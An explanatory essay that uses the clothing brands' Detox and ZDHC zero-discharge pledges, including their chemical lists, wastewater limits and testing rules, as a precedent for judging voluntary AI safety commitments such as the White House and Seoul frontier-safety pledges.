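# The clothing industry's missed zero-discharge goal as a precedent for voluntary AI safety commitments

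## What voluntary pledges are and how to judge them

In 2011 large clothing brands began promising that the factories making their clothes would stop discharging hazardous chemicals by 2020. They missed the goal. Since 2023 the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems have made safety promises, and some have already weakened or withdrawn theirs. How much should the clothing brands' record shape what we expect of the AI companies?

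Both sets of promises are voluntary pledges. A voluntary pledge is a company's public promise to do something no law requires, with no legal penalty written into the promise. A company that has signed one is a signatory. A signatory may have felt very little freedom to refuse. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, count a company as a volunteer even when outsiders have pushed it into joining. Companies can also face pressure to keep a pledge that carries no legal penalty. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems once they are running, describes industry self-regulation as an arrangement in which participating companies set the standards, and reputation, contracts and pressure from one party on another take the place of government enforcement.

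### The two industries

A clothing brand designs and sells clothes but seldom makes them. It buys from garment makers, who buy cloth from mills and dye-houses, who buy dyes and finishing agents from chemical companies. Most of the chemical use and water pollution occurs at the dye-house stage, when cloth is washed, dyed, printed and finished. The trade calls this wet processing. A brand may not know which dye-houses coloured its shirts, and the same dye-house often works for several brands. In 2011 brands set up a joint programme called Zero Discharge of Hazardous Chemicals (ZDHC). Its regional director for East Asia, Lydia Lin, explained in ZDHC's *How We Started* that brands could influence the suppliers they contracted with directly, had much less effect on suppliers further back, and had "almost no influence on the chemical suppliers".

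A frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, does far more of the work itself than a clothing brand does. It trains the model (a program that learns its behaviour from very large amounts of data), tests it for dangerous abilities, and decides whether and when to release it. It depends on other firms for chips and often for data centres, but those firms don't decide whether the safety tests happen.

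A clothing brand makes promises about factories it does not own, while an AI developer mostly promises to restrain itself. That ought to make the AI promises easier to keep, but it also makes them harder to check. Anyone can sample the water downstream of a dye-house, as the environmental group Greenpeace did in China before the brands had promised anything. An unreleased model sits on the developer's computers, so outsiders can study it only if the developer lets them.

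### Why companies promise and why governments accept

Campaigners can damage the reputation of a company that stays silent. Kirsten Brodde, who led Greenpeace's clothing campaign in Germany, told ZDHC that Greenpeace chose the industry partly because people know and wear the brands, which makes the companies sensitive about their reputations. The sportswear company adidas published a first statement on 26 August 2011 and replaced it four days later with a fuller one, after what Greenpeace's *Impossible is nothing as Adidas join Nike and Puma* calls a "lengthy dialogue".

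Fear of regulation is a less visible motive. If a pledge persuades the public that somebody is dealing with the problem, fewer people demand a law. Potoski and Prakash describe a school of research that treats voluntary programmes as a means to this end. They think the account is plausible but incomplete, since it cannot explain why campaign groups hostile to business also set up voluntary programmes. *Calling All Volunteers*, a handbook chapter on American environmental policy, offers a milder version, in which companies regulate themselves to improve their relations with regulators and others, hoping for preferential treatment later.

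Companies can also join a voluntary programme to gain a better reputation. Customers cannot see how a factory treats its wastewater, so a company that spends money on clean production needs a credible way to show it. Potoski and Prakash argue that a joint programme can do this better than the company's own word, because no single member can easily change the rules. The reward is real but uneven. In an experiment they cite, telling shoppers that clothes were made under a programme to cut water pollution made women more likely to buy them, but had no effect on men or on anyone in outlet stores.

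Some problems are too big for one company to solve alone. When a single brand asked for a safer dye, chemical makers had little reason to develop it. Volker Schröder of TEGEWA, a trade association of chemical producers, told ZDHC that new formulations became worth the investment only once a larger share of the market wanted them. AI developers have a comparable reason to work together, because nobody has settled how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and rivals that share methods and warnings can all test their models better.

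Governments have their own reasons to accept a pledge instead of passing a law. Rules cost money to write and enforce, and a divided legislature may never pass them. From 2010, British ministers had to show that alternatives such as voluntary schemes would not work before they could regulate. *Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015), by the British bird conservation charity RSPB, set out to test that policy. A pledge can also apply across borders. European chemicals law did not cover dye-houses in China, as Brodde pointed out, but a brand that buys from them can at least try to influence them.

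A pledge may also serve as a stopgap until a law is passed. In May 2023 the American president and vice president called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the companies' subsequent commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues. Critics of such arrangements worry that the temporary pledges will become the permanent policy.

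### Five questions to ask of any pledge

The clothing pledges, the older chemical programmes and the AI commitments differ in almost every detail. To compare them at all, one has to put the same questions to each:

1. What exactly did the company promise?
2. Who measures whether it kept the promise?
3. Who sees the result?
4. What happens if the company misses?
5. Who never signed?

The first thing to check in a pledge is its wording, because nobody can show that a company broke a vague promise. The eight commitments that AI companies made to the White House gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough, so Wang and colleagues had to break them into 30 yes-or-no items before they could grade the companies. A precise promise may still require too little. The RSPB researchers scored 161 voluntary schemes from many sectors, and of those they could grade on ambition, 78% did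 poorly because their targets were weak compared with the problem they were meant to solve.

Compliance with a pledge can be checked by the company itself or by someone independent, which is called third-party verification. Greenpeace's (2015) template for its Detox commitments, the individual pledges that companies negotiated with the group, left the reporting to the company. The signatory would publish its own evidence, disclose any deviation and correct it within 30 days. Outsiders can examine what the company publishes, but the company still chooses what to test and when. Potoski and Prakash list outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions as the three ways to stop members from benefiting from a programme's reputation without doing the work. All three cost money, which is one reason so many programmes lack them.

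Corporate climate targets show how easily a result can go unreported. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) followed 1,041 companies with targets for cutting their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. They found that 633 met their targets, 88 failed, and 320 stopped mentioning theirs and never disclosed an outcome. Some of the 320 had moved on to more ambitious goals, but where the researchers could work out the result from published emissions, 63% of the unreported targets would have been missed. Of the 88 companies that failed, the researchers found admissions in the sustainability reports of only 26, and the press covered just three, all among those 26.

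Sometimes the public cannot see the standard either. In August 2026 the White House was finishing a voluntary scheme for vetting frontier AI models before release. Fortune reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) that only a select group of companies would know its contents, so outsiders told that a model had passed would not know what standard it had met.

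Jiang and colleagues found that companies that announced a target got better environmental ratings and warmer press coverage, but those that later missed it suffered no measurable penalty in share price, ratings, press sentiment or shareholder proposals. Kraft Heinz and FedEx were possible exceptions. Both admitted missing their targets, newspapers put the failure in headlines, and their shares fell by roughly 6% and 4% relative to expectations in the days around the articles. Two companies prove little, but they suggest that a company may fare better by staying silent about a miss than by admitting it.

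A company may also avoid breaking a pledge by changing it. Potoski and Prakash warn that the sponsor of a programme can win a reputation for strict standards and then quietly weaken them, because reputations are slow to change. Some bodies guard against this by limiting their own power to revise standards. The International Organization for Standardization, for example, can alter a standard only with the votes of two-thirds of the members who worked on it and three-quarters of all voting members. AI developers have no such rule for their own safety policies, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of strains in AI governance, lists unilateral revision among the main weaknesses of their commitments.

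A voluntary pledge covers only the companies that join it. Greenpeace reported that by 2018 the Detox campaign had 80 committed companies, which together made about 15% of the world's clothing. Even if they had all complied fully, the other 85% would have been unaffected. Stricter requirements reduce coverage further because they make a programme more costly to join. Generous rewards may not help either. Nash's *Government Clubs* found that the government-run programmes offering the most relief from regulation tended to have the fewest members.

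Pollution from clothing adds up factory by factory, so a pledge covering 15% of production can still remove some of the harm. With AI, if the worry is a single catastrophe, one developer outside the pledge could cause it alone. Signers are also tempted to spend less on safety, because a rival outside the pledge can avoid that cost.

### Three kinds of promise

Some pledges name an end state and a date. The Detox template, for example, committed a company to zero discharges of all hazardous chemicals by 1 January 2020. A promise like this is easy to remember and, if the signatories define their terms, possible to check. But the result isn't known until late, when the managers who made the promise may have been replaced. A company can also try hard and still fail because the goal depended on other people.

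Other pledges commit the company to a procedure. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 organisations each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a developer's policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anyone can check whether the document exists, but its existence doesn't show that it makes a model safer, because a company can fully keep a procedural promise while changing very little.

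A conditional promise takes effect only if a stated condition is met. The same Seoul text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits the signatories "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. Until a model comes near a threshold, a sincere promise looks the same as an empty one. When a model does come near, its developer has a finished or half-finished product and competitors close behind, and also has the main say over whether the model has crossed the threshold. Because a conditional promise goes untested for most of its life, it is the hardest kind to judge from a track record.

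The difference between promising a result and promising a procedure limits how directly the clothing industry's experience applies to AI. The brands famously failed to reach zero discharge by a set date, and few AI commitments promise a result by a deadline. But the Detox commitments also included procedures, such as publishing wastewater tests from suppliers' factories, and these are a fairer comparison with a promise to publish a safety framework.

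### What one precedent can show

Studying a single case closely can show how a promise fails. Suppose a brand bans a chemical in its contract with a garment maker, but the garment maker buys cloth from a dye-house that never saw the contract, and the chemical ends up in the river. A reader can then look for each of these steps in other industries. A company that trains and tests its own AI model has no close equivalent of the unseen dye-house, but the lack of a penalty could matter just as much in either industry.

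The clothing industry's missed goal cannot show how often voluntary pledges fail, because a single failure is consistent with a failure rate of 10% or 90%. People also tend to choose precedents because they failed, which makes failure look more common than it is.

Studies that count outcomes across many pledges have produced different results. Jiang and colleagues followed companies reporting on carbon goals they had chosen for themselves, and 61% met their targets. The RSPB researchers examined a mixture of schemes on many subjects, some of them negotiated with governments. Of those they could grade on the same point, 64% did poorly, meaning that they missed most of their targets or that half or fewer of their members complied. Choosing a base rate for AI promises would require deciding which group they resemble, and a promise to stop building one's main product does not look much like either.

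The RSPB scores are more useful for comparing the schemes with each other. The researchers graded schemes on ambition, achievement and the share of companies taking part, where they had enough information. Of the schemes that ran alongside regulation or financial incentives, or under a credible threat of regulation, 34% did at least moderately well on every point they could grade, compared with 8% of the others. The charity favours regulation, and the researchers could grade fewer than a fifth of the schemes on all three points. For most schemes, they could not separate the pledge's effect from other changes at the time. The gap is still large enough to be a good reason to ask, of any pledge, whether a law was likely to follow if it failed.

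## The Detox campaign and the pledges of 2011

Greenpeace built the Detox campaign on wastewater samples from two Chinese textile sites. In June 2010 its investigators collected discharged water and river sediment at the Youngor Textile Complex in Ningbo, in the Yangtze delta, and at the Well Dyeing Factory in Zhongshan, in the Pearl River delta. They returned to Youngor in March 2011. Greenpeace's own laboratory at Exeter University analysed the 2010 samples, and a Dutch laboratory, Omegam, analysed the later ones. *Dirty Laundry*, which Greenpeace published in July 2011, reported the results and named clothing brands that did business with the two companies.

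### From the discharge pipe to the brand

Youngor was China's largest integrated textile company. It wove and dyed cloth, sewed it into clothes and sold them in its own shops. It said it had spent 3 million yuan (about $440,000) on a Japanese wastewater treatment system. No other industrial site discharged into the river nearby, so Greenpeace could reasonably attribute whatever left the pipe to Youngor's complex. The investigators took three samples over about 15 hours on 8 and 9 March 2011, while the water changed colour and temperature. One contained 14 micrograms per litre of nonylphenol, which disrupts hormones and builds up in the food chain. All three contained perfluorinated chemicals (PFCs), which make cloth repel water and stains.

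The Greenpeace team saw the pipe at Well Dyeing discharging only at night. A night-time sample contained nonylphenol and the related chemical octylphenol, along with high levels of chromium, copper and nickel. Greenpeace noted that inspectors were unlikely to be around at that hour, but said it did not know whether the timing was deliberate.

A few samples from two sites are weak evidence about a whole industry, and Greenpeace called them a snapshot. It also conceded that the concentrations at Youngor might look low. But it argued that persistent chemicals accumulate, so a small, steady discharge matters, and that ordinary treatment plants cannot deal with many of them. The chemicals pass through, turn into other hazardous substances or settle in the sludge. If that is right, the only dependable remedy is to stop using them, which is why the campaign demanded zero instead of a lower limit.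 Most of the findings were not evidence of lawbreaking, because Chinese rules capped the discharge of some metals but did not cover most of the substances Greenpeace found.

Greenpeace looked for evidence that large clothing companies did business with the suppliers. Some of it was public, such as the website of Youngor's knitting subsidiary, which listed adidas, Lacoste and Calvin Klein among its customers. Greenpeace also wrote to the companies with its findings before publication, and many confirmed the connection. Ten international brands, including adidas, H&M, Nike and Puma, acknowledged a current or recent relationship with the Youngor group. Abercrombie & Fitch, Li Ning, Meters/bonwe and the American shirt company Phillips-Van Heusen acknowledged one with Well Dyeing.

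Six of Youngor's ten customers (Bauer Hockey, Converse, Cortefiel, H&M, Nike and Puma) said that they did not use Youngor's wet processing. Nike said that its two Youngor suppliers were factories that cut and sewed finished cloth, and that neither bought cloth from the Youngor dye-house. According to a longer version of Nike's reply in ChinaCSR's *Nike, Adidas Among Companies Targeted In New Chinese Pollution Report* (2011), the two factories sent only sanitary wastewater to the treatment plant. Puma said that most of the fabric for its Youngor clothes came from Taiwan and Japan. If these replies were accurate, the nonylphenol in the river did not come from dyeing cloth for Nike or Puma.

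Greenpeace did not disprove the brands' accounts of what they bought from Youngor. It answered that, whatever they bought, none had a policy that would let it find out which hazardous chemicals its suppliers used and released. It compared the rules of Nike, adidas and Puma and found that all three restricted certain chemicals in the finished product but published no limits for the same chemicals in suppliers' wastewater. This accusation was harder to rebut, because a brand could prove that the cloth for one shirt came from another mill and still not know what that mill was discharging into the river.

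A second report, on 23 August 2011, largely refuted the cut-and-sew defence. Greenpeace had bought branded clothes and shoes in 18 countries and tested them for alkylphenol ethoxylates (APEs), detergents that break down into chemicals such as nonylphenol. *Destination Zero*, Greenpeace's 2018 history of the campaign, reports that two-thirds of the items contained APEs. Someone in those brands' supply chains had therefore used the detergents, even if Youngor had not.

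### Four signatures in ten weeks

Puma signed first, on 26 July 2011. TriplePundit noted that Puma took two weeks to move from the cut-and-sew reply to a promise covering its whole production. During those two weeks, activists turned up at company headquarters and shops, and staged what Greenpeace described as a synchronised dance and striptease in 29 cities.

Nike followed on 17 August. That evening, Barcelona, which Nike sponsored, played Real Madrid, which adidas sponsored, and Greenpeace projected messages about water pollution at the stadium. Greenpeace's press release, *Nike Scores 1-0 Over Adidas with toxic pollution clean-up commitment* (2011), used the match to taunt adidas. adidas published its final text late on 30 August, though Greenpeace's timeline gives the date as 31 August. Each commitment made the remaining holdouts more conspicuous, and the rivalry between sports brands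 added to the pressure from Greenpeace.

H&M signed a Detox pledge on 20 September. According to Greenpeace (2011), in the week before, activists in 12 countries covered the company's shop windows with large "Detox" stickers, while supporters filled its Facebook page with questions. About 1,200 people reposted a Twitter petition. Campaigners then spent a Friday negotiating with H&M representatives in Stockholm.

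The retailer C&A and the Chinese sports brand Li Ning joined in November 2011, when the six companies also launched the joint programme that became ZDHC. Inditex, the owner of Zara, signed a year later after nine days of protests. In 2013 the Italian textile maker Canepa became the first supplier to sign, and at least 34 other Italian textile companies followed. By 2018 Greenpeace counted 80 signatories, which accounted for 15% of world clothing production and ranged from some of the world's largest retailers to individual mills.

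Gap did not sign a Detox pledge, despite protests over a polluting supplier in Indonesia. Louis Vuitton, Dior, Versace and Dolce & Gabbana did not sign either, even after Greenpeace publicised tests of luxury children's clothes. Some of the mills that supplied luxury houses had signed by then.

### What a signatory promised

The first commitments were short. Puma (2011) promised, in less than a page, to eliminate the discharge of all hazardous chemicals from the making and use of its products by 2020. H&M, in three pages, promised to "continuously eliminate the use of all hazardous chemicals and hence achieve zero discharge" by 2020 at the latest. Both companies also promised an action plan within eight weeks.

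Both texts are based on the precautionary principle, which holds that a company should act on signs of serious harm without waiting for conclusive proof. They define a hazardous chemical by its properties, such as whether it persists in the environment, accumulates in living things, causes cancer or interferes with hormones. H&M added that this definition applied whether or not any other region had restricted the substance. The promise therefore reached well beyond existing law, but its scope was unclear. Puma acknowledged in a footnote that someone would still have to list the chemicals concerned.

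The companies also promised complete elimination. H&M defined zero discharge as the end of all releases, by every route, from its supply chain and its products, so factories would have no permitted level of pollution. The promise covered every supplier back to the dye-houses, though for the first 18 months H&M would include only the strategic suppliers it contracted with directly. Puma planned to work through its direct suppliers to influence the next tier, which did most of the wet processing.

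The third principle was the public's right to know what each factory releases. H&M described this as information "chemical by chemical", for each facility and each year, and promised the first data by the end of 2012. Other companies offered less. Puma promised to describe its progress in its annual sustainability report. Nike said its action plan would explain how it would address the need for disclosure across the industry (statement reproduced in full in SGB Media, 2011). Greenpeace announced that Nike had agreed to ensure "full transparency" about its suppliers' discharges, which went further than Nike's statement.

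Disclosure became more specific as the campaign went on. When Marks & Spencer signed in October 2012, it said it would encourage some suppliers to publish their discharge data on a website run by the Institute of Public and Environmental Affairs, a Chinese environmental group. The group's director, Ma Jun, welcomed this in Scoop's *Marks&Spencer To Eliminate Hazardous Chemicals From Clothing*. Greenpeace came to expect signatories to have their suppliers publish test results for wastewater and sludge, and to publish the names of the dye-houses. Without those names, people living beside a polluted river could not tell which brands to complain to.

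The early texts gave the companies some leeway. Puma and H&M each set a 2020 deadline but, in the same document, described the scope of the commitment as a "long term vision". Nike committed itself to "the goal of zero discharge", which is slightly weaker than a promise to achieve it. None of the three companies said what would happen if it missed the deadline, and none of their texts included the 30-day correction rule found in Greenpeace's 2015 template.

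### The eleven chemical groups

A company could not remove every hazardous chemical at once, so Greenpeace named 11 groups to start with. Besides APEs, PFCs and phthalates, the list covered:

- brominated and chlorinated flame retardants
- azo dyes that can release cancer-causing amines
- organotin compounds, used against mould and odour
- chlorobenzenes
- chlorinated solvents
- chlorophenols
- short-chain chlorinated paraffins
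- the heavy metals cadmium, lead, mercury and chromium(VI)

The groups were a starting point. A company that eliminated all 11 would still not have kept a promise about all hazardous chemicals.

APEs help water wet and clean fibres, so they are useful at many stages of wet processing. Once in a river they can break down into nonylphenol and octylphenol, which mimic the hormone oestrogen and can feminise male fish. A European Union ban on their main uses had been in force since 2005. Greenpeace also had an example of a successful replacement from North Carolina, where public treatment plants in the 1980s were failing toxicity tests because of APEs from textile mills. Neither longer aeration nor filtering with activated carbon fixed the problem. The mills then switched to another class of detergent, which cost about 30% more, and the plants began to pass.

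PFCs were harder to eliminate, and makers of outdoor clothing relied on them to repel water. Some PFCs, such as PFOS, hardly break down. PFOS also binds to proteins in the blood and collects in the liver. Fluorine-free alternatives existed in 2011, but researchers knew little about their toxicity, so a brand that switched could not be sure the replacement was safer.

Phthalates soften the plastic PVC, and textile makers use them in artificial leather and some dyes. One of them, DEHP, can interfere with the development of the testes in young mammals. A brand can find phthalates by testing its products. Product testing is less reliable for detergents, because most of the detergent goes down the drain. According to a Swedish study of T-shirts that Greenpeace cited, the residue in a garment indicates how well the factory rinsed it, not how much detergent the factory used.

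### What held the companies to their word

Greenpeace enforced the pledges and also decided what counted as a commitment. By November 2012 Levi's and the Dutch denim brand G-Star had issued zero-discharge declarations of their own, but Greenpeace's *Toxic Threads* rejected them as not credible enough. Two weeks later, on 5 December, Greenpeace published evidence of hazardous discharges from two Mexican factories that supplied Levi's, and protests followed. Levi's signed a full commitment on 13 December, and G-Star signed at the end of January.

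Greenpeace could check on brands by testing their products, which required nobody's permission. In 2012 it tested 141 garments from 20 fashion brands, bought in 29 countries and regions, and found phthalates and cancer-causing amines as well as the detergents it had found before. Positive results embarrassed brands directly because the chemicals were in clothes with their names on the label, but a clean result proved much less, for the reason the Swedish researchers gave.

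After a company had signed, the main sanction was a public ranking. In the first edition of *The Detox Catwalk*, published in October 2013, Greenpeace sorted 24 companies into leaders, "greenwashers" that had signed but were hiding weak action behind paper promises, and laggards that had not committed. It classed Nike and adidas, two of the first three signatories, as greenwashers, along with Li Ning.

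adidas responded. In June 2014 it announced that 99% of its products would be free of PFCs by 2017, and by the next ranking, in 2015, it had become a leader, as Preuss, in *Greenpeace presents latest Detox catwalk*, reported. Puma then outbid it by promising to remove PFCs from every product by the end of 2017, according to Greenpeace's *Puma leads sportswear sector to Detox*. Nike and Li Ning were still greenwashers in March 2015, when Scoop's *Greenpeace ranking reveals fashion companies' action on toxic pollution* (2015) carried the new results. A bad grade had helped to move one sportswear giant and, after nearly a year and a half, had not moved its larger rival far enough to change its label.

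Greenpeace negotiated the promises, ran the tests and awarded the grades, so the checks were independent of the companies but relied on one campaign group's attention. Greenpeace ranked fashion brands in 2013, 2015 and 2016, and retailers in 2015 and 2017. For its 2018 review, it asked the signatories to report on themselves. Another environmental group, NRDC, complained early on that the companies' work plans did not inspire confidence, and urged the companies to set dated goals for results instead of process.

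### Did investors notice?

Public pressure matters more to a company if it affects the share price. In *From Toxic to Transparent*, Sarantidis, Bougioukos and colleagues (2025) looked for such an effect in weekly share prices from January 2011 to February 2015 for 19 companies that Greenpeace had named. They measured volatility, the size of a price's swings in either direction, which investors commonly read as a sign of uncertainty. They estimated it with a GARCH model, a standard statistical tool that allows for the tendency of turbulent weeks to cluster.

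In a first set of regressions, which also controlled for Google searches for terms such as "water pollution", volatility was significantly higher during the campaign for 8 of the 19 companies. The researchers then compared the ten companies that signed within the period with the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. For each company, they calculated the change in its volatility after the campaign began and subtracted the change in the index's volatility over the same time. They repeated the calculation for the period after the company signed.

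Eight of the ten companies' shares became more volatile relative to the index during the campaign, with reported increases of 13.7% for Burberry, 5.4% for adidas and 1.3% for Puma. After the companies signed, volatility fell for eight of them, including Burberry (by 16.8%) and Nike (by 2.7%), but rose by a further 8.3% for adidas. Inditex showed no clear change in either period. Sarantidis and colleagues conclude that activist pressure unsettles investors and that giving in reassures them.

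The pattern fits that account, but the comparison is weak. The researchers compared the ten companies with the S&P 500 rather than with similar clothing companies that Greenpeace left alone, a limitation they acknowledge. Several of the ten were European, and the euro crisis was unsettling markets in the same period. The researchers found no effect when they tested false start dates, which is somewhat reassuring but does not replace a comparison with similar clothing companies. They also used July 2011 as the start date for every company, including those that Greenpeace singled out much later. Puma signed within two weeks of the launch, so its campaign period contains only two or three weekly prices.

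Even accurate estimates would have measured only how share prices reacted when companies signed the pledge. The study used no data on wastewater, and it counted a company as having complied from the date it committed, before its dye-houses had to change anything. Nike's shares became less volatile after it signed, although Greenpeace twice graded it a greenwasher in the years that followed. Greenpeace promoted adidas to leader, while its shares, on the same estimates, stayed more volatile. Determining whether the Fenghua River contained less nonylphenol by 2015 would require water samples.

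## How zero discharge was turned into lists and limits

In 2011 the brands did not know which hazardous chemicals their dye-houses were using, so the joint roadmap that six of them published that November was largely a plan for finding out. The announcement, as reproduced by dagblog, promised pilot projects at large suppliers between 2011 and 2013 to learn which chemicals the factories used and discharged. According to ZDHC's *Joint Roadmap Version 2* (2013), the brands started with basic questions, such as how to tell which restricted chemicals remained in their supply chains.

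### From "zero" to "working towards"

The first roadmap was a draft, and the brands asked a consultancy, SustainAbility, to gather outside comments on it, which took until January 2012, SGB Media reported. Greenpeace complained later that year that the roadmap set no clear dates for ending all uses of widely used hazardous chemicals and made no firm commitment to disclose discharges factory by factory. In April 2013 ZDHC held a summit in London with chemical companies, government agencies and campaign groups. The topics included "what exactly 'zero discharge' means", according to *Detoxifying the Apparel and Footwear Supply Chain* (Niemtzow, 2013).

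The second version of the roadmap came out in June 2013, when ZDHC had 13 member brands. Several had individually promised zero discharge by 2020. In the roadmap, the members jointly promised to be "working towards" seven goals, which ZDHC called "aspirational and long-term in nature". ZDHC said the members' public commitments had not changed, and each brand's own pledge still stood. But the roadmap did not commit the group to achieving any particular result by 2020.

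ZDHC set a narrower interim target for 2015. It would "strive" to phase out the first priority chemicals in the top 50% of its members' wet processing, by a measure "to be determined". It called tracking a phase-out "very tricky" and wanted a method flexible enough for each company. ZDHC needed a list of chemicals and a way to test for them before anyone could count the factories that had reached zero.

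### What may not go in

The brands' existing lists of restricted substances covered only finished products, as Greenpeace had complained in 2011. When ZDHC tested suppliers' wastewater in 2012 and 2013, it saw one way that these lists could miss discharged chemicals. A factory may clean its equipment with a restricted chemical that never touches the cloth.

ZDHC responded with the Manufacturing Restricted Substances List (MRSL), which bans the intentional use of listed chemicals anywhere in a factory that processes textiles, whether or not they end up in the product. By 2015 the member brands had a common version, 1.1.

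The word "intentional" matters because dye-houses often don't know what is in the products they buy. Dyes and detergents come as ready-made mixtures, and the seller may not disclose the full recipe. Greenpeace reported in 2018 that APE detergents were still turning up in dyestuffs, cleaning products and knitting-machine oil. A dye-house that unknowingly uses a contaminated product has not broken a ban on intentional use, but the chemical still reaches its wastewater.

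ZDHC also left some known hazards off the list. ZDHC (2019) explained in a presentation that the MRSL covers substances that have technically feasible and economically viable alternatives. High-priority chemicals without a good substitute go on a separate candidate list. This is sensible if the aim is a ban factories can obey. But the 2011 pledges had defined a hazardous chemical by its properties alone, so a chemical could be hazardous under a brand's pledge and still be permitted under the MRSL.

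ZDHC built an online database called the Gateway to make the list usable. Its chemical module lists products shown to meet the MRSL. ZDHC accepts some outside certificates as evidence, including one from the American non-profit Clean Production Action. A dye-house manager can therefore choose a detergent from the database instead of having every drum analysed. A second module holds wastewater results, which can be used to check whether the purchasing rules are working.

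### What may come out

ZDHC's *Wastewater Guidelines* (2016) set the first common limits. A study ZDHC had commissioned the year before found that existing regulations were far from requiring zero discharge and that the brands' own guidelines varied greatly. The *Wastewater Guidelines* defined zero discharge as "not intentionally using hazardous chemicals or being a net contributor" of them to the environment. "Net" means that chemicals already in a factory's water supply don't count against it. If a factory's wastewater failed, the laboratory would also test the incoming water to see how much of the chemical was already there.

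No laboratory can show that water contains none of a chemical, because every test method has a detection limit. ZDHC defined this as the lowest concentration at which an analyst can be 99% confident that the substance is present. The reporting limit is higher, and is the lowest concentration that a laboratory can measure reliably in routine work. ZDHC's rule of thumb was to set it at ten times the detection limit. Laboratories report anything below the reporting limit as "not detected". ZDHC based its limits more on what laboratories around the world could routinely measure than on how much of a chemical a river can tolerate.

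A hypothetical dye-house discharges 3,000 cubic metres of wastewater a day. The 2016 reporting limit for nonylphenol is 5 micrograms per litre, or 5 milligrams per cubic metre, so the dye-house could release almost 15 grams of nonylphenol a day while its test report shows no detection. Over 300 working days, that comes to about 4.5 kilograms.

The limit applies separately to each of the four entries the guidelines list in this group (nonylphenol, octylphenol and the ethoxylates of each), so the combined discharge could approach 60 grams a day. The detection limit for nonylphenol would be about 0.5 micrograms per litre by the ten-times rule. At 3 micrograms per litre, the analyst could be sure that the chemical was present and would still report it as not detected.

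Suppose the dye-house releases 24 grams of nonylphenol a day. In 3,000 cubic metres of water, the concentration is 8 micrograms per litre, and the dye-house fails. If it uses 6,000 cubic metres, the concentration falls to 4 and it passes, although the same 24 grams reach the river. ZDHC tells suppliers not to dilute their wastewater to meet a concentration limit. But a mill that rinses its cloth wastefully gets the same advantage without trying to cheat, and installing water-saving machines may raise a mill's readings.

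The amount that can go unreported varies widely between chemicals. The table applies some of the 2016 limits to the same 3,000 cubic metres a day.

| Substance | Reporting limit (micrograms per litre) | Daily discharge at the limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| PFOS, a persistent stain repellent | 0.01 | 0.03 g |
| Each chlorobenzene | 0.2 | 0.6 g |
| Each chlorophenol | 0.5 | 1.5 g |
| Nonylphenol | 5 | 15 g |
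| DEHP, a phthalate | 10 | 30 g |
| Direct Black 38, a dye in the group "carcinogenic or equivalent concern" | 500 | 1,500 g |

"Not detected" is close to zero in the everyday sense for PFOS, but a discharge of 1.5 kilograms a day can still count as "not detected" for the dye. The nonylphenol limit is strict enough to catch the kind of pollution that began the campaign, since Greenpeace measured 14 micrograms per litre at Youngor in 2011, nearly three times the limit.

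### Three levels for ordinary pollution

The guidelines also set three levels of performance, called foundational, progressive and aspirational, for what ZDHC calls conventional parameters, such as temperature, acidity and the general load of dirt in the water. One of these, chemical oxygen demand, measures how much oxygen it takes to break down the pollution. Its limit is 150 milligrams per litre at the foundational level, 80 at the progressive and 40 at the aspirational.

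Suppliers had a year to meet the foundational limits where these were stricter than their permits. ZDHC expected them to reach the aspirational level by 1 January 2020, or at least the progressive level with a plan for further improvement. Each chemical on the MRSL has a single reporting limit instead of these three levels. Suppliers also had to meet those limits by 1 January 2020, so the original deadline remained, but the target was a laboratory threshold rather than literal zero.

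The heavy metals cadmium, lead, mercury and chromium(VI) were one of Greenpeace's 11 priority groups, but the guidelines listed them with the conventional parameters, to which, ZDHC wrote, "the notion of zero does not apply". The foundational limit for mercury was 10 micrograms per litre, and the aspirational limit was 1. The invented dye-house could discharge 30 grams of mercury a day and meet the foundational limit. ZDHC's *Wastewater and Sludge Guidelines* (2025) removed the limits on these four metals and arsenic for factories that send their wastewater to an outside treatment plant. Those factories now have to measure and report the metals.

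### Who takes the sample, and who pays

Under the 2016 rules, qualified laboratory personnel, not factory staff, collect the water and keep a record of who has handled it. They combine portions taken at least once an hour over six hours or more, while the factory is running and rain is not diluting the discharge. The laboratory must be accredited and pass a comparison test. It sends the results straight to ZDHC's platform if the supplier has given permission. These rules provide third-party verification of the measurement, which the standard Detox commitment did not guarantee.

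ZDHC required two rounds of testing a year, one by the end of April and the other by the end of October. Each round had to sample at least six hours of wastewater, so as little as twelve hours could represent a year's production. ZDHC also expected suppliers to accept unannounced visits, and in 2025 it introduced "semi-announced" sampling to make results more consistent.

Where the laboratory takes the sample also affects the result. In 2016 the main test was on water leaving the site, after any treatment. Since persistent chemicals can settle in the sludge, a clean sample at the outlet doesn't prove that the factory stopped using them. The first guidelines let individual brands ask for tests of untreated water, and left the sludge limits blank until ZDHC had more data. ZDHC (2024) listed untreated wastewater as a sampling point for every type of factory and introduced pass-or-fail limits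 for MRSL chemicals in sludge. Both changes make it easier to detect chemicals the factory used, even if treatment removed them from the water.

Suppliers are responsible for having the tests done and bear much of the cost. Signatories told Greenpeace in 2018 that testing was still expensive and that suppliers were reluctant to spend their limited resources on monitoring. ZDHC hoped to reduce the cost by having the laboratory test once and letting every brand use the result. A laboratory may be wary of upsetting a factory that pays it, though accreditation and direct reporting reduce that risk.

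A factory that exceeds a limit has 30 days to upload an explanation of the cause and a plan to correct it, and must then have its water and sludge retested. ZDHC's *Wastewater and Sludge Guidelines* (2026), updated on 1 December, keep the basic remedy of finding the cause and planning a correction.

People living downstream were less assured of seeing the results. The 2016 guidelines said only that ZDHC "may" make wastewater data public. In 2018, Greenpeace was still urging ZDHC to guarantee unlimited access to the data, including the names of the factory and the brand that had placed the order. In its contribution to Greenpeace's report that year, ZDHC described the Gateway as publishing verified results.

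### Whose list should count?

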